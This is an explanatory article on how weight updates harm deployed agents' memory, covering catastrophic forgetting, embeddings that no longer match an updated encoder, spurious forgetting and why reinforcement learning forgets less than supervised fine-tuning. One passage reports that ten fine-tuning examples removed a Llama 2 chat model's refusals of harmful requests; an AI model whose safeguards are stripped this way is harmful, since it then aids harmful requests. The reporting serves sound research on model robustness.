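# How updates damage the memory of deployed learning agents: forgotten skills and stored memories that no longer match the model

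## What does a learning agent remember, and where is it kept?

A learning agent is a computer system that carries out tasks over many steps and changes its behaviour based on experience. Most such agents today are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text, commands or movements. Training stores some of what the agent learns in the network's weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The rest is kept in files, databases and temporary working data that the network reads while it runs.

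Developers update the weights of deployed agents to correct faults, add abilities or move to a better model. These updates can damage an agent's memory in two ways. The agent can lose an ability held in its weights, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is sharp and caused by training on something else. Or a stored item can remain intact, but the updated model may fail to find it or may misinterpret it.

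### Four places of memory

Suppose a household robot has cameras, two arms and a language model that chooses its next step. To unload the dishwasher, it recognises a mug, closes its gripper around the handle and sets the mug down the right way up. These skills are stored in the model's weights, along with general knowledge such as where mugs belong. The robot acquired both in training, before it came to the house. *MEM*, by Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, presents a robot memory system from the company Physical Intelligence. The system starts from a language model with about four billion weights and adds a component with 860 million more to produce movements. What the model knows about mugs is spread across many weights, not stored in a single one. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), statistical patterns across the weights encode the information, and the network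 uses it implicitly whenever it computes an output.

Halfway through the job, the robot has put away three bowls, and its own arm hides the fourth. It now needs a record of the last minute or so, which the network carries in a running state. In a recurrent network, this is called the recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the network updates at every step using the latest input. A transformer, the design behind most language models, instead stores a key and a value in each attention layer for every token, which is a small piece of text or image. The network matches later tokens against the key, and the value holds the content those tokens receive when they match. The keys and values are kept in the KV cache so that the network need not recompute them.

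Some systems use both forms. *Learning to Live* (2026), a report by the AgiBot Yuanzheng Research Team, describes a robot that recorded a full day in and around an office building. A small model processes the video at one frame per second and reuses cached attention and recurrent states, so it does not reprocess the whole history at each frame.

A running state usually lasts as long as a task or a conversation, so *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, classes KV caches as short-term or session-level memory. One exception is the memory system for robot planning in *KEEP* (2026), which saves KV pairs in a lasting store. The store grows with every token, so the system keeps it in the computer's slower main memory and loads only the relevant segments onto the graphics processor.

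At 8:10 the robot's camera records a pair of reading glasses on the kitchen counter, and the robot saves the sighting in case someone asks for them later. An agent's episodic memory is its stored records of particular past experiences, which it can look up later. To make the record searchable, an encoder, which may be part of the main model or a separate model, turns the picture or a caption of it into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers or more. This vector is the sighting's embedding. A model's latent space is the space of internal vectors it uses to represent its inputs. The encoder is trained to give inputs with similar meanings nearby vectors. The index is the searchable collection of stored embeddings.

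The robot memory system ReMEmbR captions short segments of video with a vision-language model and embeds the captions into a vector database together with the time and the robot's coordinates, according to Abrar Anwar, one of its developers. A language-model agent then searches these records by text, place or time, repeatedly if necessary, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The AgiBot robot's memory of its day holds 1,296 selected images. The record format has fields for text and image embeddings and for details such as the capture time, the robot's position and the people in view.

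One of the residents asks for decaffeinated tea after lunch from now on, and the robot writes this down in a file. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a real system that keeps lasting facts and preferences in curated text files and the day's events in dated notes. Text memory also includes logs of past actions and skill files, which contain instructions or program code for a procedure. The word "skill" can therefore mean something stored in the weights, such as how to grip a mug handle, or something stored in a file, such as a recipe. Text can also serve as a running state. The robot of Torne and colleagues tracks its progress through a kitchen task in a sentence such as "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter", which the model revises as the task moves on.

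### How the robot finds a stored memory

Suppose a resident asks a robot where the reading glasses are, and the robot answers with a nearest-neighbour lookup. We can show the arithmetic using embeddings of two numbers each.

1. When the robot saved its sightings, the encoder gave the glasses on the counter the vector (0.80, 0.60), the cat on the sofa (0.00, 1.00) and a parcel at the front door (−0.60, 0.80).
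2. The same encoder now turns the question into the vector (0.96, 0.28).
3. The search program compares the question with every stored vector. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, as here, it is the sum of the products of matching numbers. The glasses score 0.96 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.60 = 0.94, the cat 0.28 and the parcel −0.35.
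4. The program returns the record with the highest score, including its picture, time and place. The language model reads the record and answers that the glasses were on the kitchen counter at 08:10.

Large indexes use shortcuts to avoid comparing the question with every item, and many systems return several candidates. The AgiBot system merges rankings from keyword matching, text embeddings and image embeddings. All such embedding searches rely on the question and the stored items sharing one latent space. If a different encoder handled the question but produced vectors with the same number of entries, the program would still compute cosines and return a nearest record, and nothing in the arithmetic would reveal the error.

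### Three kinds of update

Weights can change in small training steps while the agent works. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights shift when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. In periodic fine-tuning, developers collect data for hours, weeks or months, train the existing model further and then deploy the new version. In replacement, they swap in a different model, which may have a different architecture.

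| Update | Weights | Running state | Stored vectors and index | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous small steps | Change slightly, again and again | Can stay in use across steps, so that older weights computed part of it | Old entries stay; new entries differ slightly if training includes the encoder | Stays the same; its reader changes gradually |
| Periodic fine-tuning | Change by a larger amount at intervals | Usually ends with the session, unless the operator carries it across the switch | Old entries stay; the gap to new entries can be larger if training includes the encoder | Stays the same; a retrained model reads it |
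| Replacement by a new model | A new set takes over | Often unusable, since the number and size of layers may differ | Old entries stay; a new encoder may produce vectors of another size | Stays the same; a different model reads it |

All three kinds of update directly change only the weights. The other three places keep their contents until somebody rebuilds or deletes them, so those contents may no longer match the model.

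Whether an update affects stored vectors depends on whether it changes the encoder that computed them. The AgiBot team trained its video-watching model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and left the visual encoder frozen. The image embeddings that the robot's memory compares come from SigLIP2, a separate image model. Another round of the same training would not affect those embeddings, but a new version of SigLIP2 could make the whole image index unreliable. The same training would affect the video-watching model's cached states, because it changes the part of the network that computes them. The record format can also store the versions of the programs that produced each derived field, so a maintainer can later tell which entries an older version made.

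### A changed model and a changed world

A memory can also become wrong because the world has changed. If a resident picks up the glasses at 09:00, the record from 08:10 is out of date, even though the encoder, the index and the language model still work as before.

Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, studied this problem without any change to the model. In their simulated households, a robot had to find objects by searching at most three rooms. On day 14 one resident fell ill and stayed at home for ten days, which changed where many objects were. For these objects, the robot's rate of choosing the right room on its first try fell to about a third that day, then recovered during the illness. The rate also fell for a method that used no language model, only a list of the rooms where each object had turned up, most recent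 first, so a weight update can't have caused that drop.

Old records still had some value. In a longer run, the same resident fell ill again on day 32. For objects that changed rooms, the room list lost 31 percentage points on the first day of the second illness, compared with 59 on the first day of the first. When Wang and Srivastava deleted all sightings from the first illness, the improvement disappeared. The run had only three households, and they take the result as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. It is still a reason to keep outdated records, with their dates, in case the old routine returns. A record that is misread because the weights changed needs a different repair, since its content may still be correct and deleting it would lose good information.

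A mismatch between stored memories and an updated model can look like a change in the world. The AgiBot system compares the embedding of an older picture of a place with that of the latest one, and a low cosine similarity prompts the agent to inspect both pictures for a change. If the encoder had been updated between the two embeddings, the similarity could fall even though nothing in the room had moved. Running the old weights on the same question and the same store helps to tell the two causes apart. If the old weights find the record of the glasses and the new ones do not, the update is at fault. If both versions point to the counter but the counter is empty, the glasses have moved since the record was stored.

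### How deployed agents learn in 2026

Agents in use today learn mostly through text and stored records. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), a post by the AI company Engram, calls text memory such as notes, wikis and skill files the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) observes that most efforts to adapt language-model agents extend the context or build memory systems, and typically assume a frozen model. Changing a model's weights takes a lot of computation and may overwrite or distort earlier knowledge, as *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) points out, while a new note takes effect as soon as the agent reads it.

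An agent can improve a lot this way. *Learning to Live* reports an experiment in which a coding agent wrote new search tools for a robot's memory while the underlying model's weights stayed the same. Correct answers rose from 12 of 30 runs to all 30. Half of those runs repeated the tasks the coding agent had built the tools for, so the other half is a fairer test. In those 15 runs, correct answers rose from 9 to 15.

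Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The model does not learn while users talk to it, and developers later train and test a new version. In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, the report of an October 2025 research seminar, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues write that the prevailing practice is to retrain models from scratch as new data arrives, which they consider unsustainable. Training can also make text memory more useful. Engram gave a model a fixed set of notes, trained it by reinforcement learning to use them, and measured accuracy gains of 7 to 20 percentage points.

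Some companies retrain their models far more often. The software company Cursor collects users' responses to its coding model Composer, converts them into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights. If the new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) does well on a set of tests, Cursor releases it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the whole cycle takes about five hours. For Tab, its code-completion model, Cursor reported that releasing a checkpoint and gathering enough user responses for another round of training took between one and a half and two hours. Cursor keeps these cycles short because the training works best on data produced by the current version of the model.

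This is still periodic fine-tuning with a test before each release, not continuous learning as in the CodeBot example. However, Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. With a new checkpoint every five hours, such a task could start under one set of weights and finish under another.

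## Why does training on something new damage an old skill?

A neural network uses one set of weights for everything it can do. Training on a new task changes those weights to reduce errors on that task, and ordinary training doesn't check how the changes affect older skills. *Replay in Deep Learning* (Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) explains that catastrophic forgetting happens because a network must change its weights to learn, and some of those weights were critical to what it learned before.

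In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe the damage can be. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, such as 1 + 6 and 6 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of practice on the twos, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero by the fifteenth. In the human experiments that French compares with this one, people also forgot one list of word pairs while learning another, but they did so gradually.

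### Why learning one thing changes another

A network with two weights is enough to show the interference. Its output is the first weight times the first input number, plus the second weight times the second. Suppose it already gives the right output for the input (1, 0), and training must raise its output for a new input, (0.6, 0.8), by 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in proportion to the new input, so it adds 0.6 to the first weight and 0.8 to the second. The output for the new input rises by 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, but the output for the old input, which was correct, rises by 0.6. If the new input had been (0, 1), which does not overlap with the old one, the old output would not have changed.

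Two tasks can interfere in a deep network even if their inputs look quite different, because interference depends largely on how much the internal vectors produced by those inputs overlap. This overlap also helps the network generalise. A robot that has learned to grip one mug can grip a similar one because both mugs produce similar internal vectors. French attributes both the generalisation and the forgetting to shared weights.

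### How much one training step costs the old skill

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on a task, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower it. Let L(w) be the loss on the old task when the weights are w, and suppose training on that task ended at a minimum of L, where no small change to the weights can lower the loss. Developers then take one training step on a new task.

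The new task's gradient, g, has one entry for each weight, which gives how fast the new loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, by −ηg, where η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. For a small step, a standard expansion gives the old loss at the new position:

L(w − ηg) ≈ L(w) − η·(∇L)ᵀg + (η²/2)·gᵀHg

Here ∇L is the gradient of the old loss. This gradient is zero at a minimum of that loss, so the middle term disappears and the old loss rises by about (η²/2)·gᵀHg. The superscript T turns the column vector g into a row, so the product is a single number.

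H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the old loss. It is a square table with one row and one column per weight. Each diagonal entry measures how sharply the old loss bends upward as one weight changes, and the other entries measure how pairs of weights interact. At a minimum of the old loss, gᵀHg is never negative, so to this order of approximation the step either harms the old task or leaves it unchanged. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, state the same result as a proposition about agents that modify themselves.

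In an example with two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and H = diag(4, 0.1), the old loss curves sharply along the first weight and hardly at all along the second, and the two weights do not interact.

- If g = (1, 1), then gᵀHg = 4 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.1. Multiplying by η²/2 = 0.005 gives a cost of 0.0205.
- If g = (0, √2), then gᵀHg = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the cost is 0.001.

The two gradients have the same length, so both steps move the weights equally far, but the first does about twenty times as much damage. If a gradient of that length pointed entirely along the steep weight, the damage would be 0.04.

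The size of the update also matters, because the old loss rises with the square of the distance the parameters move. If the gradient stayed at (1, 1) for ten steps, the old loss would rise by 2.05, a hundred times the rise from the first step. One small update can therefore look harmless on an old task even if continuing the same training would ruin performance on that task.

An early account, *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), linked forgetting to the curvature of the old task's loss and how far the weights move. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) argued that curvature explains only part of forgetting. When training started from the same minimum of the same first task, the amount of forgetting varied significantly with the choice of second task. The formula is consistent with both findings because the second task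 determines g.

Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning*, tested how the direction of an update affects forgetting. They split a set of images with 100 classes into 20 tasks and trained networks on one task after another. In some runs, they removed the part of each update that lay along the steepest directions of the earlier tasks' losses. A vision transformer lost an average of 25 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks under ordinary training, 16 points when they removed ten directions per earlier task, and 11 points when they removed twenty. Results varied widely between runs, but forgetting fell in the same order in a second type of network. Networks like these can have around a million weights, and so around a million directions. According to earlier measurements that the paper cites, the loss is nearly flat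 along most of them, which would explain why removing so few directions can reduce forgetting so much.

### Where the formula stops holding

An agent's weights may not be at a minimum of the loss for every old skill. When they are not, the middle term of the expansion is nonzero, and for small steps it outweighs the curvature term. Its sign depends on how the gradients of the old and new tasks line up. If they point in similar directions, training on the new task can also improve the old skill.

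The formula also loses accuracy as the weights move further. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured its error on a network small enough to compute H in full, which learned to recognise handwritten digits at five rotations, one after another. With a very low learning rate, the old loss rose by 0.30 on average, and the formula missed the true value by 0.15. A learning rate a thousand times higher moved the weights almost seven times as far. The old loss then rose by 2.26, with an average error of 1.55.

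Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned language models with 60 million weights on program code and compared the formula's predicted loss on the original training data with the measured loss. The two were close at low fine-tuning learning rates. At higher rates, the formula usually predicted more damage than occurred, and the gap was wider for models with longer pretraining (the first, general stage of training). For language models, the formula is therefore better as a rough upper limit on the damage than as a forecast.

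The loss rises whenever the right answer becomes less probable. Even an exact figure for the loss would therefore not show whether the network no longer holds the information or still holds it but now favours a different answer.

### Is the old skill erased or only out of reach?

Suppose after an update the household robot no longer puts mugs away when asked. Its weights may no longer encode the movements, or they may still encode them but the request now triggers some other behaviour. In the second case, a different request or a short round of training may restore the skill.

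Researchers raised this possibility soon after the first experiments. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network often relearned very quickly what it had apparently forgotten. According to French, later work showed that some forgetting is more thorough than this.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that a language model implicitly infers from the prompt which task it faces, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data. Lost abilities returned when the prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data, as O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* Because a prompt changes no weights, this is strong evidence that fine-tuning had not erased the abilities that returned.

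Retraining is a weaker test because it may teach the skill again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented people with random birthdays, employers and other attributes, trained a model on 100,000 of them, and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. At various points, they briefly retrained a copy of the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Knowing one invented person's birthday does not help with anyone else's, so any correct answers had to come from facts still in the weights. The copies scored close to 100% while the original model's accuracy was falling, and 96% at the end of training on the new people.

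Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, and they also found it in a safety test. Training a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples cut the share of harmful requests it resisted from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the share back to about 99%. The safety test is weaker evidence about what survived, because refusing is a general habit that a model might learn from scratch with ten examples.

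The speed of the collapse suggests that the facts may not have been erased, since 150 steps is very little training for erasing facts about 100,000 people. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found similar timing in language models fine-tuned to follow instructions, whose scores on other tasks dropped rapidly at the start and then stayed roughly stable.

O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces of forgotten facts without retraining. They taught a model with four billion weights twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled. When they trained each fact by repeating a single statement, the model ended up answering only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. In the 54 cases where it failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained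 when the model first learned it. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later, so newer facts were displacing older ones in the model's answers. A raised probability is only indirect evidence that traces of a fact remain. It covers one sentence per fact, and O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the facts.

#### How one update can hide many facts

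Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can lose access to thousands of facts at once. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns, employers and other attributes came from separate lists. They then trained it only on new people whose attributes came from B's list. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the same training continued, then declined slowly. No fact about group A appeared in that training, so the recovery can only have come from information that survived the collapse.

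The cause is the same overlap as in the two-weight example, but on a larger scale. All questions about hometowns have a similar form, so their internal vectors share a large common part. Each update for a new person therefore shifts everyone's vectors in the same direction, towards the new people's list of answers. The vectors for group A barely move relative to one another, but the model now picks their answers from the new people's list. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this common shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

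The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in which a transformer rescales each internal vector to a standard size. When the vectors share a large common shift, rescaling shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. This doesn't interfere with learning the new facts early in training. Later the model has to distinguish between the new people, so training reduces the shift, which also lets the model recall the old facts again.

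Palit and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered by itself, apparently because a product's type gives some information about its maker and the common shift stayed useful. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The study covered only one pretrained model, but the intervention is direct evidence that much of that model's forgetting was a loss of access to facts it still stored.

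#### Evidence of real overwriting

The slow decline in these experiments has a different cause. Besides the common shift, each old fact's vector drifts towards the answers of the new facts that resemble it most. These small changes accumulate, and removing the common shift does not reverse them.

*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) uses a linear probe to separate the two kinds of loss in image classifiers. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the frozen network's internal vectors for old images. Forgetting is shallow if the network misclassifies those images but the probe can still sort them, and deep if the probe fails too. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting, while networks that started from random weights could lose more.

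Their theory also explains how the remaining information can disappear. After long training without old examples, what is left of an old class lies in directions that the new task does not use. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, then shrinks this remainder exponentially. If each step removed one part in 10,000, about 37% would remain after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. An old skill that a developer could restore soon after one update may therefore be impossible to restore after several more.

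When a network has no room left, learning something new unavoidably overwrites something old, and no change of prompt can recover what was lost. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that language models can store roughly two to four bits per weight, which is at most about three megabytes for a model with six million weights. Marek and colleagues trained one model of that size on about 20 tokens of text per weight and another on 17,000, then taught both Spanish while penalising changes to their earlier predictions. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The heavily trained one improved in Spanish only by losing some of its English, and a stronger penalty only shifted the balance between the two languages. A small model trained on both languages together until it stopped improving also could not do well in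 both, so the order of training was not the cause.

### The stability–plasticity trade-off

A learning system needs both plasticity, the ability to take in new information, and stability, the ability to keep what it has already learned. Changes that help one often hurt the other, and researchers call this the stability–plasticity trade-off or dilemma.

The two-weight example from the curvature calculation shows that the tradeoff between learning a new task and preserving an old skill can vary. With g = (1, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the full step lowers the new loss by about 0.2 and raises the old loss by 0.0205. If developers change only the flat weight, the new loss falls by about 0.1, half as much, but the old loss rises by only 0.0005. If the new task's gradient were instead (√2, 0), all of the learning would come from changing the steep weight, so any progress on the new task would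 raise the old loss.

Marek and colleagues argue that learning new skills and keeping old ones are not inherently opposed. They trained a model with two million weights on addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition of three-digit numbers, one task after another, and its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed each time. When they mixed in examples of earlier tasks that the model had generated itself, it kept all four skills. The model had enough capacity for all of them, but forgot because nothing in the first training procedure rewarded retention. In their view, the trade-off depends on whether training rewards retention and whether the network has spare capacity.

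Both conditions can be hard to meet in a deployed agent, because its developers may not have examples of every skill that users rely on. Another difficulty is that what helps a model generalise to new facts may also stop it from recovering old ones, as Palit and colleagues conclude from the results with OLMo 2 1B. The model learned the facts about real products faster than those about invented people because the products shared some structure, and that structure also kept the old facts hidden.

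### When a network stops being able to learn

Loss of plasticity is the opposite failure. A network that has trained for a long time can become harder to adapt, even while its loss on the current data keeps improving. Watts and colleagues list several observed cases. In reinforcement learning, it appears as primacy bias, where early experience influences later learning too much. In supervised learning, starting from trained weights can worsen later training.

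A common type of network unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. An update can make the sum negative for every input, so that the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on its output, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A network that accumulates many such units has fewer working units to learn with, although its existing skills may still work.

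Loss of plasticity is easy to confuse with a shortage of capacity. The overfilled models of Marek and colleagues failed to learn enough Spanish under a strong penalty for changing their earlier predictions, but all of them could still reach the target under a weak penalty, with severe forgetting. A network that has lost its plasticity learns poorly even without a penalty for forgetting. Developers can check for this by training the old network and a fresh one of the same design on the same new data, with no penalty on either. If only the fresh network learns the task, the old network's training history is the likely cause.

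## How much do current agents forget when their weights are updated, and what limits it?

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, updated agents lost between almost none and nearly all of an old skill. Most of the difference comes from what the new training data contain and how much the training changes the model's behaviour.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found very little forgetting in most of its tests. The agents learned through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded attempts at a task more likely. An agent built on a language model with seven billion weights scored 86.50 in WebShop, a simulated online shop, after training there. It still scored 86.32 in the shop after further training in TextCraft, a game about crafting items, and it did slightly better at TextCraft than an agent trained only on that game. Agents trained in five environments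 in a row did about as well as an agent trained on all five at once, although they forgot more in a household simulation and a search task than in the other three.

Another model of the same size lost far more. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a mathematics model's score on 500 competition problems from 56.6% to 73.0%. They then trained it on 25,000 coding examples by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers. Its maths score fell to 42.3%, well below its original score, while its coding score rose by only five points.

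The table adds three more studies. In *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained the model that finds skill files for an agent. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught simulated robots ten tasks one after another. In the *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) taught a model with 120 billion weights Welsh and command-line work.

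| Study | Model | Training | Old skill before | Old skill after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning in WebShop, then in TextCraft | WebShop score 86.50 | 86.32 | 28.59 before any of this training |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning in BabyAI, a grid world | WebShop score 28.59 | 10.25 | 38.30 after training in TextCraft instead |
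| Sabbaghi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning on maths, then supervised fine-tuning on code | Maths 73.0% | 42.3% | 56.6% before the maths training |
| Murtaza and colleagues | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Supervised fine-tuning on mostly synthetic tasks | 85% of useful skill files found | 65% | 85% with gentler training and a penalty |
| Liu and colleagues | Pi0, a robot model | Imitation of demonstrations, ten tasks in turn | 91% success | 70 points lower on average | No average loss with replay |
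| Drayson | Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | Supervised fine-tuning on new data mixed with replay | Maths 93.6% | 94.0% | No run without replay at this size |

### Skill files that an agent can no longer find

Some agents use a separate model, called a router, to pick the skill files a task needs. Murtaza and colleagues at the insurer Manulife studied a router that picks from 34,396 skill files. It uses an encoder with 600 million weights and returns the ten files whose embeddings are nearest to the task's. The team had few real records of which skills had helped with which tasks, so they used large language models to write synthetic ones. Only 157 of the 13,271 training examples in the main experiment were real.

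Recall here is the share of a task's useful files that appear among the ten retrieved files. Fine-tuning raised recall from 0.534 to 0.577 on new synthetic tasks, but lowered it from 0.549 to 0.507 on 21 real tasks and from 0.850 to 0.650 on ten command-line tasks from a different benchmark. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the size of that last drop precisely. Its direction is more certain, because six tasks got worse and none got better, and the same training also lowered retrieval scores on six larger public datasets.

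A separate experiment on 75 real tasks suggests that the synthetic data is part of the cause. The original encoder had a recall of 0.604. Recall was 0.607 after training on real examples alone, 0.586 after training on both real and synthetic examples, and 0.578 after training on synthetic examples alone. The real tasks had between three and four useful skills on average, while the language model wrote each synthetic task around a single skill. The router trained on both kinds of data still found at least one useful skill as often as before, but more of the other useful skills dropped out of its top ten.

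The skill files never changed, so an agent that stores its procedures as text can still lose access to them when someone fine-tunes the encoder that searches for them.

### Robots that remember if they keep practising

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. Developers usually build it on a model pretrained on images and text, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations. Liu and colleagues tested two such models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up and placing objects.

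Without any protection, Pi0 and GR00T both forgot most of what they had learned. On the set of tasks with different objects, Pi0 reached 91% success on each new task and GR00T 96%. After training on later tasks, their success on earlier ones fell by an average of 70 and 75 percentage points, respectively. The resistance to forgetting in the paper's title appeared only with replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into training on new ones. When the researchers stored 1,000 moments from each old task, about 20% of its data, the average drop in success on this set of tasks was close to zero for both models.

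The same replay prevented less forgetting in smaller robot models without pretraining. Across all four LIBERO task sets, three of these models lost an average of 13 to 25 points, while GR00T lost 3 and Pi0 gained slightly. With 100 stored moments per task, the pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points and the smaller ones lost 40 to 50. With ten per task, every model forgot almost everything.

Low forgetting can also mean that a robot learned little. A version of Pi0 that started from random weights showed no forgetting on average with the large replay store, but it had reached only 66% success on new tasks, compared with 86% for the fully pretrained version. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of vision-language-action models under reinforcement learning, raises the same concern. Studies should therefore report success rates on new tasks alongside forgetting scores.

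Liu and colleagues also retrained Pi0 on the full data for a task it had forgotten, and it returned to its earlier peak performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. A small model without pretraining needed between a third and almost twice the original number of steps. The contrast suggests that the pretrained model had kept something useful, although retraining can also teach a task afresh.

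### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

In most direct comparisons, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a language model with three billion weights mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal success on the new task. Under reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks (for the robot, opening and closing drawers) barely changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached the same level on the new task only with a substantial loss on old ones, and the loss was steepest for mathematics.

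*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate caused less forgetting, but the models then did not reach the same score on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

#### Why a model's own answers move it less

Suppose someone asks the household robot where the reading glasses are. Its model answers "on the counter" with probability 0.4 and "they are on the kitchen counter" with probability 0.1, and names a wrong place the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model and rewards any correct one, so in the ideal case the probabilities of both correct answers grow in proportion, to 0.8 and 0.2. If the developers instead use supervised fine-tuning, and all their example answers use the longer sentence,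 the probability of that sentence rises to 1. Both updated models always name the right place, but fine-tuning has also replaced the model's usual wording.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how much the answers have changed. If π₀ gives the old model's probabilities and π the new model's, then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. In the example, reinforcement learning gives log 2 = 0.69 and supervised fine-tuning gives log 10 = 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the proportional change is the smallest possible, by this measure, among all changes that make every answer correct. Under certain conditions, the standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the closest such solution that the model can represent. They call this preference RL's Razor.

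A small change on the new task need not mean a small change on old ones, so they tested whether the two were related. They trained a small network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They plotted forgetting of the clothing images against KL(π₀‖π) on the digits, which is the theorem's measure with the two models exchanged. A single curve fitted the results from all the training methods and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The theorem's own version accounted for 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved, including one that weighted each change by its estimated importance to the old task, accounted for 34% to 58%.

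In language models the curve accounted for 71%, so other causes matter too. It is still a useful warning sign because developers can measure it on the new task without data from old tasks.

#### What makes the difference

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and usually also makes bad answers less likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on science questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on where the answers came from, not on whether the method used wrong ones.

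Supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning with the right examples. For the digit task, the researchers calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL. Training on those labels preserved more of the old skill than reinforcement learning did. In practice, nobody can calculate such answers for a language model, but developers can get closer to them by training on answers the model itself produced.

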